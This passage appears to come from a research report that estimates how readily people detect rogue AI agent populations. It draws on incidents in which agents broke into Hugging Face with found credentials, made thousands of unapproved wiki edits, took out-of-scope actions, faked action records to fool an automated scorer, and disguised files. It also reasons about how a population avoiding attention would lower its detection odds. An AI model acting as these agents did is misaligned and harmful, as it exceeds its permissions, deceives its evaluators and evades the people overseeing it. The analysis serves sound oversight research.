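| OpenAI's package server | Over 70,000 messages and files, 8–13 July alone | An internal team, about two weeks after the first message | 69 days |
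| Hugging Face | 17,600 recovered actions | Its own monitoring, about two days into the breach | About 5 days to recognise an AI agent, 9 to learn that it was OpenAI's |
| AISI's tests | 122 runs, 19 out-of-scope actions | AISI, from its own records | None needed, since AISI had started the agents |
| German wiki | About 17,000 edits | A moderator, within 26 days | About three months |
| Wikimedia | Millions of requests, plus unapproved edits | Whoever dealt with a partial outage in May, if the agents contributed to it | About five months |

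Hugging Face was unusually quick, taking two days against a median of 14 in the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. It had three advantages that the wiki's moderator lacked: it runs a platform for AI models, it used AI to sort its security signals, and its staff had good reason to consider that the intruder might be an AI agent.

The wiki's detection rate per edit can also mislead. One recognition in about 17,000 edits gives a p of 0.00006, the same as for Hugging Face, but the match is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other. The wiki recognition came from a search for old traces, two months after the edits had almost stopped, so another 17,000 edits in June might not have changed its date.

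In the Wikimedia and Tencent cases, which both came to light in October, recognition also depended on somebody deciding to look. A per-interaction probability p can't represent that very well, because a search covers thousands of interactions at once.

### How far the evidence carries over

The agents of 2026 were mostly not trying to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

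The agents did try to hide some of their activity. They disguised many of their files and did some cleanup on the last day. But a population with a reason to avoid human attention would probably take fewer than 17,600 actions to get into one company, so the detection rate from this case is likely too high for it.

The rate also has the same bias as Grimes's, because it comes only from a case that somebody found. Suppose the true p were 0.000006, a tenth of the estimate. An intrusion of 17,600 actions would then have about a 10% chance of detection. If ten such intrusions took place, defenders would probably catch about one, and an analyst who knew only about that one would still put p at 0.00006.

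When agents run on a developer's machines, the developer can search past runs for agents that went undetected. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found, for example, that agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to create a private dataset and two small applications on the site. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anybody at Hugging Face noticing at the time, so Hugging Face, which caught the agents in July, had apparently missed others in May.

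Developers could use such searches to measure p properly. They have records of what their agents did to outsiders, and they could ask those outsiders which actions they had noticed. Dividing the number of noticed actions by the total would give a p that accounts for the misses, at least for agents that aren't trying to hide.

The Hugging Face case doesn't cover most of what a rogue population has to do. OpenAI's agents used its computers and credentials they found, so they didn't have to rent servers or pay bills. The case is evidence about intrusions, which contribute only 0.0003 of the 0.0063 expected detections per added copy in the running example. Purchases, accounts, human contacts and upkeep make up the other 95%, and the case provides almost no evidence about them.

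But the 0.0003 may itself be far too low. It is based on the assumption that only about one alert in 470 leads somebody to conclude that a rogue AI is responsible, while Hugging Face's staff identified an AI agent within days once they examined its actions closely. If one intrusion in ten led to full recognition, κ would rise from 0.0063 to about 0.106, and a population that needed an intrusion for every new copy would reach an even chance of recognition after about seven copies instead of 110. One in ten is probably too high, because most intrusions are presumably much smaller and quieter than this one, and most victims are less alert than Hugging Face. But a population that spreads mainly by breaking into well-defended companies would take a much bigger risk than the running example implies.
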